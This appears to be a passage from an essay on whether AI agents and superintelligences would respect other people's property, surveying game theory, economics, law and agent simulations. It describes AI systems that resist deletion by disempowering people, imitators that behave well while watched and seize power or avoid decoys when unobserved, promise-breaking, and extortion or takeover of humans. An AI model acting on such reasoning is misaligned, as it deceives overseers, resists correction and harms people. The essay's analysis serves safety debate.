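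Real people are harder to read, so Gauthier assumed that they are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their character better than by guessing but not with certainty. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, let *p* be the chance that they recognise each other and cooperate. When a straightforward maximiser meets a constrained one, let *q* be the chance that the first exploits the second. In all other encounters both sides defect and earn 1/3.

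A constrained maximiser gains an extra 1/3 whenever it succeeds in cooperating and loses 1/3 whenever it is the victim, so on average it earns

1/3 + *rp*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains an extra 2/3 from each successful exploitation, so it earns

1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

The first amount is larger when *rp* is greater than (1 + *r*)*q*, or

*p*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*.

If half the population is constrained, constrained maximisers do better than the others only if the chance of mutual recognition (*p*) is more than three times the chance of exploitation (*q*). With *p* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.2, they average about 0.43 and the others 0.40. If *q* rises to 0.3, they average slightly less than the others. The principle is hardest to establish where it is rare. The ratio of *p* to *q* must exceed 11 if only one agent in ten is constrained, and it must still exceed 2 if nearly all are.

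### Being constrained or only seeming so

The formula rewards agents that others take to be constrained. The most common objection is that an agent that seemed constrained but cheated at the right moment would do better than a sincere one. Gauthier's answer, as given in Koons (1994), is that among translucent people an agent is more likely to pass for constrained if it really is. Gauthier added that constrained maximisers have good reason to become better at spotting cheats.

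This is plausible for human beings, who find it tiring to fake a character for years in front of people who know them well, but Gauthier wanted a result about rational agents in general. If straightforward maximisers could imitate constrained ones perfectly, constrained agents would trust both kinds equally often. Then *p* could not be higher than *q*, and the condition would fail however many constrained agents there were. Straightforward maximisers also have good reason to get better at avoiding detection.

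Another objection is that even if an agent benefits from being disposed to keep agreements, it doesn't follow that keeping one is rational when the agent would gain more by cheating. Gauthier held that if a disposition is rational, so are the actions that follow from it. But the same reasoning applies to threats. An agent might benefit from being disposed to destroy the server of any owner who refuses a low price, because most owners would give in. By Gauthier's reasoning, it would then be rational to destroy a server after a refusal, even though the agent would gain nothing by doing so. He could answer that the proviso forbids such threats, but then the proviso protects the owner, and the disposition only makes the agent consistent.

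Mintoff also objects that Gauthier treats the share of constrained maximisers as fixed while one agent chooses a disposition, when the other agents are making the same choice and each is trying to anticipate the rest. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning may therefore apply only to a single rational agent joining a population that follows simple rules. A rational newcomer among honest people might well find that it benefits from being honest, but this doesn't explain how the others became honest.

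By 2013 Gauthier himself had given up the claim that rational agents would be constrained maximisers.

### People outside the bargain

Critics also complained that Gauthier assumed the proviso when he should have derived it. If self-interest is the only starting point, an agent that can profitably threaten the owner has no obvious reason to bargain as though it couldn't. Gauthier replied that bargains made under threat don't last. In his book, he tells of masters who free their slaves in return for a promise to keep serving them, which the former slaves have no reason to honor once the whips are gone. Similarly, the owner who rents out a server for 0.5 a night will stop as soon as better locks are available. An agent that wants a lasting arrangement should therefore not start from threats.

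The reply works as long as the victim may one day be able to leave the arrangement. If the agent can always pick any lock the owner can buy, the arrangement can last indefinitely. The reply also gives a reason only to agents that want an arrangement, and the agents that clog the neighbour's connection want nothing from her.

Gauthier accepted that his theory, which bases morality on mutual advantage, does not protect those who have nothing to offer, such as animals and people so disabled that they can never contribute anything. In his view, we may care about them out of feeling, but rational bargainers don't owe them that care. This is a serious gap for a principle about outsiders, because the neighbour, who has nothing to bargain with, needs the principle more than the server's owner, who can at least rent out the server.

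### Agents that read each other's code

Gauthier's agents have to judge one another from the outside. Software agents might fit his theory better than people do, because in principle one program can read another's code.

In *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems*, Nallur and Collier proposed a way of applying the theory to software. Their agents would play many different games, recognise one another across games, simulate the consequences of their actions and negotiate rules of behaviour. Rules that lasted would become a code of conduct. They reported no results, and they stated without justification that an agent will not deviate from a code it has agreed to, which is the step Gauthier was trying to justify. Designers can impose this compliance on agents they control, but then the agents keep agreements because they were designed to.

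Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe what agents could achieve by reading each other's code, without assuming that they keep their word. In their example, two charitable funds each have $10,000 left to give away. Both value a dollar spent on the climate at 2. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3, and we can assume that neither cares about the other's streets. If both clean streets, each values the result at 30,000. If both give to the climate, each gets 40,000. If only one gives to the climate, it gets 20,000 and the other gets 50,000. The payoffs are evenly spaced, so this is Gauthier's game with larger numbers.

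Suppose each fund submits a computer program that reads the other fund's program and then allocates its own fund's money. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither fund could do better by submitting a different one. The simplest cooperative program checks whether the other program is identical to itself, then gives to the climate if so and cleans the streets otherwise. When both funds submit this program, each gets 40,000. A fund that submitted anything else would get at most 30,000. In Gauthier's terms, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0.

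However, this program cooperates only with exact copies. If one fund's programmer adds a comment to the code, the two programs no longer match and both funds clean streets. Mintoff points out a related difficulty for constrained maximisers. If each of two agents cooperates only when it expects the other to, nothing settles what either should expect, and they may wait for each other forever. Defining a constrained maximiser instead as an agent that cooperates with other constrained maximisers is circular. Programs can get stuck in the same way if each begins by running the other to see what it will do, because neither ever finishes.

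Logicians and computer scientists have found solutions. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues, and later the AI researcher Andrew Critch, designed programs that cooperate if they can find a proof that the other program will cooperate. These rely on Löb's theorem, which says roughly that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Here the statement is "both programs cooperate". If a proof of it existed, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. Anyone can prove this from the two programs' code. By Löb's theorem, the statement itself is then provable, so both programs find a proof and cooperate. The programs can differ in many details as long as each can reason about the other.

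Oesterheld's own, simpler solution is a program that cooperates immediately with a probability of 1 per cent, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its choice. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of the simulated programs cooperates immediately, which takes about 100 steps on average. Each program in the chain then copies that choice, so the original two also cooperate. A program that always cleans streets gains very little from the 1 per cent chance of immediate cooperation. It averages 30,200 against Oesterheld's program, compared with the 40,000 it could have had by cooperating.

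These results show that rational players can bind themselves to conditions like Gauthier's, but it is much less clear that real AI systems could. The neuroscientist and AI researcher Steven Byrnes asked how one AI system could prove to another that a file it sends really contains the code it runs. Carl Shulman, another researcher, replied that two AI systems could jointly build a third to carry out their bargain, then take turns transferring small amounts of resources to it so that neither would risk much at any point. They could also let the third system examine their secrets and report only whether their claims were true. To do this, however, the systems must control resources they can visibly hand over.

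Nobody can read a language model's goals from its file, even a genuine one, so another agent would have to run the model and watch its behavior. In the mathematical setting, a simulated program receives the same input as the real one, so it cannot detect the simulation. A language-model agent, however, might notice signs of a simulation and behave better there than elsewhere.

Readable code also does little to protect people who aren't players. The server's owner has no program in the game, and the neighbour couldn't check an agent's code even if its operator published it. Agents that can read each other's code would find it easier to keep a bargain that harms her. They could also identify anyone who cooperates unconditionally. A constrained maximiser earns 2/3 from such a cooperator, while an agent that cooperates only with those able to withhold cooperation earns 1. Gauthier's comparison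 omits this more selective agent, which would outperform his constrained maximiser whenever it met unconditional cooperators.

### Boundaries among strangers

Critch has suggested that restraint might spread more widely, even among agents that never meet. He focuses on boundaries, which are roughly whatever separates one region of physical or abstract space from another, such as a cell membrane, a fence, a digital firewall or the password protection on a stranger's server. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side.

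Critch imagines civilisations too far apart to exchange signals. Each can still reason about which norms the others would accept, knowing that the others are doing the same. He expects this reasoning to favour norms of consent, because living and thinking beings depend on boundaries to exist and function, whereas a norm about following fashion has no such basis. He calls the outcome "acausal normalcy" because the civilisations arrive at shared norms without affecting one another.

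The usual explanation for why an agent might care what distant strangers would accept starts with an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that two theories of rational choice give different answers in this case. Under evidential decision theory, the agent should cooperate, because if it does, its copy has probably done so too, whereas under causal decision theory it should defect, because its choice does not cause the copy's choice. An agent that follows evidential decision theory might respect other people's boundaries partly because its own restraint is evidence that similar agents elsewhere are restrained too.

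That reason weakens as the other agents become less similar. An agent can infer almost nothing about what a stranger will do from how it treats that stranger's server. An agent confident that it is stronger than everyone else would also gain less from a general norm of restraint, since it has less to fear from intruders. Critch does not claim to have shown that boundary norms would win general acceptance, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey them.

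*Being nicer than Clippy* (Carlsmith, 2024) makes a moral case for restraint rather than a prediction. Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to turn the universe into paperclips. Carlsmith thinks people conflate two complaints about it, that it would kill people and take what belongs to them, and that it would spend the resources it controls on something worthless.

To separate the complaints, Carlsmith imagines a group of people who love paperclips. They are kind, keep the law and fill their own garages with paperclips. Most of us would find this a waste, but in a liberal society it is their business, like collecting stamps or listening to noise music. Carlsmith calls a wish to stop them a "meddling preference", because it concerns what others do within their own sphere. He thinks someone who woke up with great power in a civilisation of peaceful paperclip-makers should probably leave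 most of it alone.

This is more demanding than giving equal weight to other people's welfare, which wouldn't stop an agent from using the server after a refusal. Carlsmith's niceness means giving weight to what others want, but also treating some things as theirs to decide. An agent with that attitude would accept the refusal even though using the server would do more good than harm. Like the non-imposition principle, this attitude needs an account of what belongs to whom, and Carlsmith admits the details are difficult. For instance, he allows people to cross a boundary to stop child abuse or genocide, and he leaves open how far a community may tax its rich to help its poor.

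Carlsmith says he isn't claiming that many agents would converge on this ethic, but he thinks it has practical advantages. Free and tolerant societies attract talented people, and secure boundaries save resources that would otherwise go into conflict. These advantages depend largely on the parties having comparable power, which he thinks people and AI systems could have during important stages of AI development. He suggests offering AI systems with different values a fair share in the future, so that they have a reason to work with people before anyone knows who will end up stronger.

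### Imitation

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Byrnes explained why such advantages may not select for agents that hold the principle sincerely. An agent that cares only about the state of the world in the distant future can respect boundaries when a reputation for doing so is useful, then seize power whenever it expects to get away with it. Other things being equal, it will shape the distant future more than an agent that also cares about keeping the norm, because it has every option the sincere agent has and some that the sincere agent refuses.

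In the server example, the owner could learn little about an agent's sincerity from a good record. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that could go on renting the server every night gains from breaking in only if the owner's chance of noticing is below about 26 per cent. The imitator pays on nights when the chance is higher than that and breaks in on the others, while a sincere agent pays every night. Even a thousand payments on nights when the owner was watching closely would therefore not help the owner tell them apart.

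People face the same temptation, but Byrnes thinks they are poorly equipped to act on it. Most people who seem cooperative have social feelings that make them cooperate, and those who lack such feelings tend to be impulsive and impatient. Few can appear sincere for years and then betray their allies at the best moment. A patient AI system might have no difficulty doing this. Much of the evidence that honesty benefits people, including the evidence that makes Gauthier's translucent people plausible, may therefore have little bearing on AI systems.

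Byrnes believes designers could build a powerful AI that was not an imitator, one that could invent technology and improve itself but also had stable preferences about following norms. He gives humans as an example. He doubts whether such systems could compete with less scrupulous ones. An owner who wanted to know which kind had rented the server could set up a decoy that looked unguarded and record every login. This would catch a careless imitator, but one that suspected a decoy would assume it was being watched that night and pay.

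## Would a much more powerful AI have reason to spare the weak?

The imitator pays for the server only because the owner might catch it. A superintelligence might have nothing to fear from the owner, or from any court or government. Some economists and legal scholars still expect it to leave people much of what they have, because people would be worth more to it as producers and trading partners than as victims. Critics reply that it would have this reason only as long as people were useful to it.

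### Buying zinc or stealing it

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, modelled a superintelligence that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy it at the market price or steal it. Thompson first assumed that people can punish theft, then removed their defences one at a time.

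Suppose governments are still strong enough to fine the AI, limit its electricity or cut off its internet access. Zinc it steals is worth 10 to the AI, zinc it buys is worth 4 after subtracting the price, and a theft that people punish leaves it with −5. The AI therefore buys the zinc if it expects punishment. People will punish a theft if they would lose 6 by letting it go but only 3 by recovering the zinc and punishing the AI. If they would lose 8 by punishing it, they will put up with the theft, and the AI will steal because it can foresee this.

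Thompson accepts that people might sensibly tolerate some theft by AI systems, as societies tolerate some crime. This leaves a large gap in people's protection against imposed costs. The server's owner loses 6 from a break-in but would spend far more on a lawsuit, so a threat that protects a zinc mine may not protect the owner.

Now suppose no government can punish the AI, but equally strong AIs control the neighbouring territories. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. If the local AI takes everything this year, it gets 150, but so many people leave that it gets only 10 a year afterwards. If it takes 40 a year, they stay. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, taking 40 a year is worth 40/(1 − 0.9) = 400, while taking everything is worth 150 + 10 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 240. More generally, let *S* be the value of taking everything, *T* the smaller yearly take,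 and *s* what the AI can still take each year after people have left. The AI holds back if

γ ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*),

which is 110/140 here, or about 0.79. Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It protects people only if they can take their productive capacity with them and some rival really does take less. If the AIs agree among themselves to take the same share, leaving gains people nothing.

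If people cannot leave, the AI may still take less from them to protect its future income. Thompson took this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a territory has reason to take less from his subjects than a passing bandit would. People who expect to lose everything have little reason to make more zinc than they need, so taking everything still brings in 150 once and 10 a year afterwards. A tax of 40 keeps people working, and the threshold is again 0.79.

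Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to spare the weak, because a program with backups has no natural lifespan. But an AI that expects to lose control of its territory may be impatient no matter how long it could run. If it has a 30 per cent chance each year of being replaced by a newer system, its discount factor is at most 0.7, so it takes everything.

A patient AI would protect people only for what they produce. Thompson says the same reasoning would apply if it enslaved them, because a patient owner would provide food, education and medical care as far as these raised output. This limits cruelty, but it gives the AI no reason to keep alive anyone who will never produce zinc, much as Gauthier's theory left out people with nothing to offer. Even the producers it spares bear a cost, since they lose 40 a year to an AI they never agreed to pay.

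In Thompson's bleakest case, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future income to protect. It would steal any large stock of zinc, so people make only enough for themselves, which is not worth stealing. If the AI wants more, it has to pay in advance and wait for people to make it. Suppose the zinc is worth 10 to the AI after subtracting the payment, and it could get 6 by ignoring people and working on something else. The AI pays people if its discount factor for the wait is at least 0.6, since 10 times 0.6 is 6. Otherwise it leaves them alone in poverty. Thompson adapted this case from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

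The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has made, but it might be able to capture the people who could make it. Refusing to produce zinc protects them only if the AI can't force them to work. Whatever the AI trades for the zinc also has to be something it can't take back when it collects the zinc, such as a vaccine that people have already used.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only when people cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient.

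### The replacement test

Thompson assumes that the AI's yearly income falls once it has taken everything. This is reasonable for a king who needs subjects to work his mines, but a superintelligence might run the mines with robots.

With the discount factor still at 0.9, the yearly tax of 40 is worth 400. A single seizure worth 150 is worse if nothing follows it. But if the mines, land and power stations that the AI seizes yield 50 a year without any people, starting next year, the seizure is worth 150 + 50 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 600, so the AI does better without its subjects.

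Seizing everything can be better for the AI even if robots bring in less than the tax. Let *R* be what the seized resources yield each year without people. With a discount factor of 0.9, seizing them is better if 150 + 9*R* is more than 400, which means *R* must be above about 28. A more patient AI needs better robots before it will seize everything; with a discount factor of 0.99, *R* must be above about 39. But the threshold never rises above 40, however patient the AI is. Once robots can bring in more than the tax, patience makes things worse for people because it increases the AI's gain from seizing everything. If *R* is 50, that gain is 200 with a discount factor of 0.9 and 1,100 with 0.99.

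If robots aren't ready yet, a patient AI may just delay the seizure until they are. Suppose they take ten years to build. Taxing people for ten years and then seizing everything would be worth about 470 to the AI today, compared with 400 for taxing them forever.

So people could lose everything to a patient AI if it could replace them. Moving to a rival wouldn't help if the rival could replace them too, since it would have no reason to attract them.

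Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to do less harm, and that the worse the harm, the more reason they would have to find a way to pay. But it is hard to see what they could pay with if the AI needs nothing they have.

### What comparative advantage shows

Thompson expects people to stay useful because of comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain by trading with someone who is worse at everything. A superintelligence might mine zinc better than people do and still leave the mining to them, because its computing power is worth more when used to design spacecraft.

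Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a worked example in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. The country of Freedonia needs 6 hours of labour to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns. Sylvania needs 10 hours for each batch. If both want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns and they don't trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania works 50. But a hot dog takes as much labour as 2.25 buns in Freedonia and only 1.5 in Sylvania, so it makes sense for Sylvania to make more of the hot dogs. If Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45, so both gain even though Freedonia is better at making both foods.

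The example compares trade only with leaving each other alone, not with Freedonia taking Sylvania's land. Trade saves Freedonia 1 hour. If conquering Sylvania took 2 hours and the land then saved 5, conquest would save it 3 hours. Comparative advantage shows that two parties can gain from trade while each keeps its property, but not that the stronger will let the weaker keep its property. Yudkowsky's historical example is the European conquest of the Americas. Settlers traded with Native Americans, but the land could be worth more to them than the trade, and in many places they took it.

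The gains from trade also depend on which resource the AI is short of. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that people don't need computer chips to live. An AI short of chips could therefore gain by hiring people to maintain its servers, which would free its chips for work it values more. Energy is different, because a human body runs on about 100 watts and growing its food takes much more. An AI short of energy would do better to replace a human worker with an efficient robot and take the energy the worker was using. Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would overcome an energy shortage, perhaps by developing fusion power, and then be limited by chips.

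Even if trade continues, people may not earn enough from it to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* uses horses as a warning, as there are fewer of them than there used to be. Horses can still pull carts, but their work is often worth less than their hay. An AI can also be copied in minutes, while raising a human worker takes about twenty years. If a copy can do an hour of someone's work for 10 cents, an employer who cares only about cost will pay that person no more than 10 cents.

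*AGI will not make labor worthless* replies that people are far from perfect substitutes for AI systems, so they can specialise and trade with them. It also expects people to own the AI systems and spend the gains on things that other people can make, though it admits that this argument is not a mathematical proof. The argument is plausible for an economy in which people stay in charge, but it doesn't show whether a superintelligence in charge would let them keep anything.

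### Ants and sunlight

*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that we would trade with ants if we could talk to them. It responds to people who think a superintelligence would never bother to trade with us, and who often point out that we don't trade with ants. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. For $5 a day, the colony might clean the floor of a small cafeteria more cheaply than a person could. Ants could also clear pipes or mend cracks that people can't reach. We can't force ants to do this work, so we could only get it through trade. But we can't tell them what we want or what we would pay, whereas an AI could easily tell us.

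Grace admits that the comparison is less favourable to people in one way, because ants can do many things that we can't, while AI systems may eventually be able to do everything that people can. She expects this to take a while, so people might remain useful for some tasks even after AI systems become very powerful.

Her simplest example of trade is less reassuring than the cafeteria one. If we could tell ants that we would kill them unless they left the house, they could leave and save us the effort. An AI could offer the same bargain to people living on land it wanted. Both sides would prefer this to a massacre, but the AI would not need to pay for the land.

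Yudkowsky argues against the hope that a superintelligence will spare people because they need so little. Earth receives only about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and being rich does not in itself give Arnault a reason to send someone $77. Nor would he buy a cookie for $77 if he could get the same cookie for less elsewhere. Similarly, Earth could trade for its sunlight only if it produced more with that light, by the AI's standards, than the AI could produce itself.

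How little the AI would have to give up does matter if it cares about people at all. An AI willing to give up a billionth of its resources for them would leave them their sunlight, which takes less than half that amount. Yudkowsky replies that people's safety would then depend on the AI's concern for them, which he doesn't think developers can reliably create.

An AI that cared a little about people might also keep them alive without leaving them the Earth. By Yudkowsky's figures, 800 gigawatts would be enough to power every human body, only a fraction of the sunlight that reaches the planet. An AI that wanted people to survive, but didn't care how they wanted to live, could take the rest of the sunlight.

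An AI might also have modest goals and never want that much energy. Yudkowsky replies that if an AI escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call it a failure and build another. He expects companies to keep building more ambitious systems because these make more money. If he is right, modest AIs would not protect Earth unless they were able and willing to stop the ambitious ones.

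### Legal rights for AI systems

An AI and a person can trade only if each can keep what the other hands over. Under present law, an AI system can't own anything or make an enforceable contract, and the company that owns it may delete it. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that these rules would put people and capable AI systems in a Prisoner's Dilemma. They focus mainly on AI systems of roughly human ability, which might escape human control but could lose a fight.

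In Salib and Goldstein's account, a company gains by deleting an AI whose goals match its own by 40 per cent and replacing it with one whose goals match by 80 per cent. The first AI can foresee this, and deletion would stop it from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. Because governments would take the company's side, the AI also has a reason to disempower people in general. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the result with the following payoffs, with people's payoff first.

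| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| People leave AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Threatening to punish the AI for attacking would achieve little, since it already expects people to delete it. A legal right not to be deleted would help only if exploiting the AI produced enough for both sides. Companies would still exploit it, but they would have to leave it something. The AI must get more than 1,000 to prefer obedience to an attack. People must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AI alone, and then it would gain by attacking them. A total of 5,000 is enough to meet both conditions, but 3,999 is not.

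Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and bring tort claims for damage to themselves or their property. An AI could then sell a vaccine design for computing time and use that time for its own goals. Without the right to sue, it would have to accept bad terms from anyone who could threaten to destroy it.

When courts enforce the contract, each side earns 3 per exchange. A side could gain 5,000 by attacking, but only once, while exchanges can continue indefinitely. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking.

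This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally mean only that more exchanges were necessary, but this is true only if the discounting is very slight. With a discount factor of γ per exchange, an endless series of payments of 3 is worth 3/(1 − γ), which is above 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. If γ is 0.9, the series is worth at most 30, however long it lasts. The condition is easier to meet if exchanges are frequent, since a discount factor of 0.9994 a day is equivalent to about 0.8 a year. The result therefore depends on how quickly trade creates value compared with what an attacker could seize. The model also keeps the attacker's gain at 5,000, although trade would make the victim richer and so increase what the attacker could seize.

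Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that war would be possible even if the rights worked, because each side would do best to trade if it expected the other to trade, and to attack if it expected an attack. Suppose peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to people, and they think the AI will trade with probability *p*. Trading is then worth 6,000*p* to them and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), so they trade only if *p* is above 1/2. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000, the threshold falls to 1/6. Salib and Goldstein hope that granting the rights would itself help convince AI systems that people intend to trade.

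Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trade have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, randomly chosen Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings concern people who may continue to need one another. Salib and Goldstein also mention Edward I of England, who expelled the Jews when his debts to them came due. He was strong enough to do without his creditors, and a superintelligence might be strong enough to do without humans.

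Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would not restrain an AI that could defeat people while losing almost nothing and gained nothing from trading with them. They think only an extremely powerful AI would be in that position. They would also deny AI systems the right to improve or copy themselves freely, because doing so could quickly change the balance of power.

### One law for people and machines

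The economist Robin Hanson has argued that law might protect people even after their work lost its value. He compared living among far more capable machines to retiring in a foreign country, where a retiree has few skills to sell and mainly needs the local people to respect her savings. He therefore thought people should worry less about the machines' goals than about whether people and machines share the same law. If the machines also used that law to keep peace among themselves, they would have a reason to uphold it, and people could live off their property.

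This argument could pass the replacement test, since it doesn't require people to produce anything, but it works only if the AIs have a reason not to make an exception for people. Suppose ten powerful AIs could divide up everything people own, and each would gain 5. If this set a precedent that gave each AI a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 to the others later, the expected loss of 10 would outweigh the gain. If the AIs could reliably limit the exception to people, that chance might fall to 2 per cent. The expected loss would then be only 2, and they would gain by taking the property. Many human societies have drawn such a line, strictly protecting their own citizens' property while taking land from outsiders or enslaving them.

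The AI researcher Matthew Barnett has made a similar case for bringing AI systems within the law. He imagines an AI of about human ability that wants only paperclips. If it can own property, it can openly buy or manufacture them. Theft and fraud would be worse plans, because people might respond by switching it off. Barnett accepts that an AI that valued stealing for its own sake would still behave badly under such a law, but he expects such goals to be rare.

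Byrnes objected that the same reasoning also gives an AI a motive to harm people. Owning property lets it make more paperclips, but it might make even more if it also secretly caused a pandemic. AIs don't get sick, and many could profit from the upheaval. An AI might take the risk if people were unlikely enough to find out.

Barnett had cited Fearon's point that rational parties can usually find a bargain that both prefer to war. Byrnes replied that the bargain may amount to extortion. An AI could offer not to cause a pandemic if people doubled its wealth, then return with a larger demand. As people became weaker, the terms would get worse, until the AI needed to offer only a painless death. The server's owner faced the same kind of extortion on a smaller scale, agreeing to rent the machine for 0.5 because the alternative was a break-in.

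Barnett argues that in the near future, people would still control much of the physical world and could retaliate. In the longer run, he expects people to be too unimportant for AIs to bother harming, much as hunter-gatherers rarely obstruct anyone's plans today. But people can suffer without obstructing anyone. Hunter-gatherers, for example, have often lost land because someone else wanted it.

Barnett accepts that AIs might treat people as people treat wild animals, harming them without hostility, as when people clear forests. He replies that people, unlike animals, can negotiate and might enhance their own abilities to keep up. He adds that AIs might protect less capable agents because newer AIs will one day overtake them, just as people have a selfish reason to support respect for the old. This last argument again depends on whether AIs could make an exception for people. An AI that expects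 to become obsolete has reason to want protection for obsolete AIs, but that reason doesn't extend to people, because the AI will never become human.

Barnett and Byrnes also disagree about why people obey the law. Byrnes attributes it to their social feelings, which he doesn't expect powerful AIs to share. Barnett thinks societies learned through trial and error to respect property and contracts, because these helped people cooperate. He expects AIs facing similar problems to learn to do the same.

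Barnett accepts that cheating spreads when it works, as when students use ChatGPT to do their schoolwork, but he points out that schools can respond by making students work under supervision. This is his best reply to the worry about clever cheats, because it relies on institutions adapting rather than on everyone being honest. But schools can adapt because they still control the exams. If AIs became powerful enough to control the courts and the police, people could no longer change the rules when an AI found a profitable way to break them.

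### Promises made while the AI is weak

While people can still switch an AI off, they might try to get it to promise to treat them well. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such a promise would be worthless. It considers a deal in which people let a young AI grow into a superintelligence, and in return the AI agrees to use a large share of the universe's resources to give them a good future.

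People keep promises partly because they dislike cheating, even when nobody would find out. This may be because a good reputation helped our ancestors, and evolution could more easily produce a general dislike of cheating than a precise sense of when cheating was safe. AI training works differently, so it would be unlikely to produce the same feeling. An AI would also have no practical reason to keep its word once it was too powerful for people to punish.

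Even if an AI could bind itself, people wouldn't know whether it had done so. Suppose a working used car is worth $10,000 to a buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the seller wants $8,000. A buyer who can't tell them apart should pay only if the chance that the car works is at least 80 per cent. But a seller who can recognise ignorant buyers will show them the broken cars and save the good ones for mechanics. Programs that can read each other's code might avoid this problem. People are like the ignorant buyer because they can't yet examine a young AI and work out what it would do as a superintelligence.

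*If Anyone Builds It* concedes that weaker AIs may keep their promises, especially if developers have trained them to speak like honourable people. But a superintelligence that grew out of such an AI might not consider itself bound by those promises, just as most adults don't feel bound by what they promised at age four.

This is a strong case against relying on one great promise, and Salib and Goldstein reach the same conclusion for a different reason. They say that a contract in which people and AIs agreed not to destroy each other would be unenforceable, because no court would be left after a breach. They propose small contracts instead, which courts could enforce as long as they had power over both sides. The critics' best answer is that an imitator would keep all of these contracts until it no longer needed the courts.

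Thompson avoids the problem of trust by having the AI keep its side of the deal first. In the deal with the young AI, people go first by letting it grow, and the AI is supposed to keep its side later, when nobody can make it do so. People could reverse the order by asking for vaccine designs now instead of a share of the universe later. They would keep the vaccines whatever the AI did next, but the vaccines would not stop it from taking their land.

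## What do present AI agents do when others bear the cost?

Nobody can yet test how a superintelligence would treat people, but researchers can watch what today's language-model agents do when their success leaves someone else worse off. Some of the evidence comes from games and simulated markets, where the losses aren't real. Some also comes from the real world. Since July 2026, two AI companies and a British government institute have found that agents in their security tests had attacked outsiders.

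A cost to another person can play three different parts in an agent's plan. It is the aim if the agent wants that person to lose. It is a means if the plan works by using that person's property, money or trust, as when an agent runs a simulation on a stranger's server. It is a by-product if the plan would work just as well without that person, as when two agents' traffic clogs a neighbour's connection.

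### Fishing from one lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one language model draw on a shared resource. In the fishing version, a lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent decides how much to catch, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. The other versions involve sheep on a common pasture and factories that pollute the same river. The agents succeed if the resource lasts a year.

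When the lake is full, the five agents can each take 10 tons a month without reducing the stock. Suppose one takes 20 tons in the first month while the others take 10. Only 40 tons remain, and these grow to 80, so from then on each agent can take just 8 tons a month without shrinking the stock further. If they all do that for the remaining eleven months, each of the four careful agents ends the year with 98 tons instead of 120. The greedy one catches 108 tons, which is also less than 120.

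Only the largest models made the resource last, and the best of them succeeded in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Success depended heavily on letting the agents talk to each other. When a greedy newcomer joined an established group, catches became less equal and cooperation sometimes collapsed.

Since overfishing usually hurts the greedy agent too, many of these failures look more like bad planning than indifference to others. Piatti and colleagues added a sentence to the agents' instructions, modelled on the moral question "What if everyone did that?", warning that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a certain amount. This helped, but the sentence also reveals the largest safe catch, so the agents may have needed the arithmetic more than the moral reminder. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) supports that reading, since it found that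 large models could preserve the resource with or without the sentence, while smaller ones failed without it.

Researchers have since tried giving such groups elected leaders, reputations and sanctions. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses GovSim to study agents that govern themselves and can change their own rules. All this work studies costs to members of the group. Everyone who loses fish can complain in the next discussion, and the river version does not include anyone living downstream.

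### Reasoning models and the common pot

In the public goods game, a selfish player keeps its money out of the common pot. Hintze and Adami simulated this game with players much simpler than today's AI models. Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, contributed less to the pot than other models.

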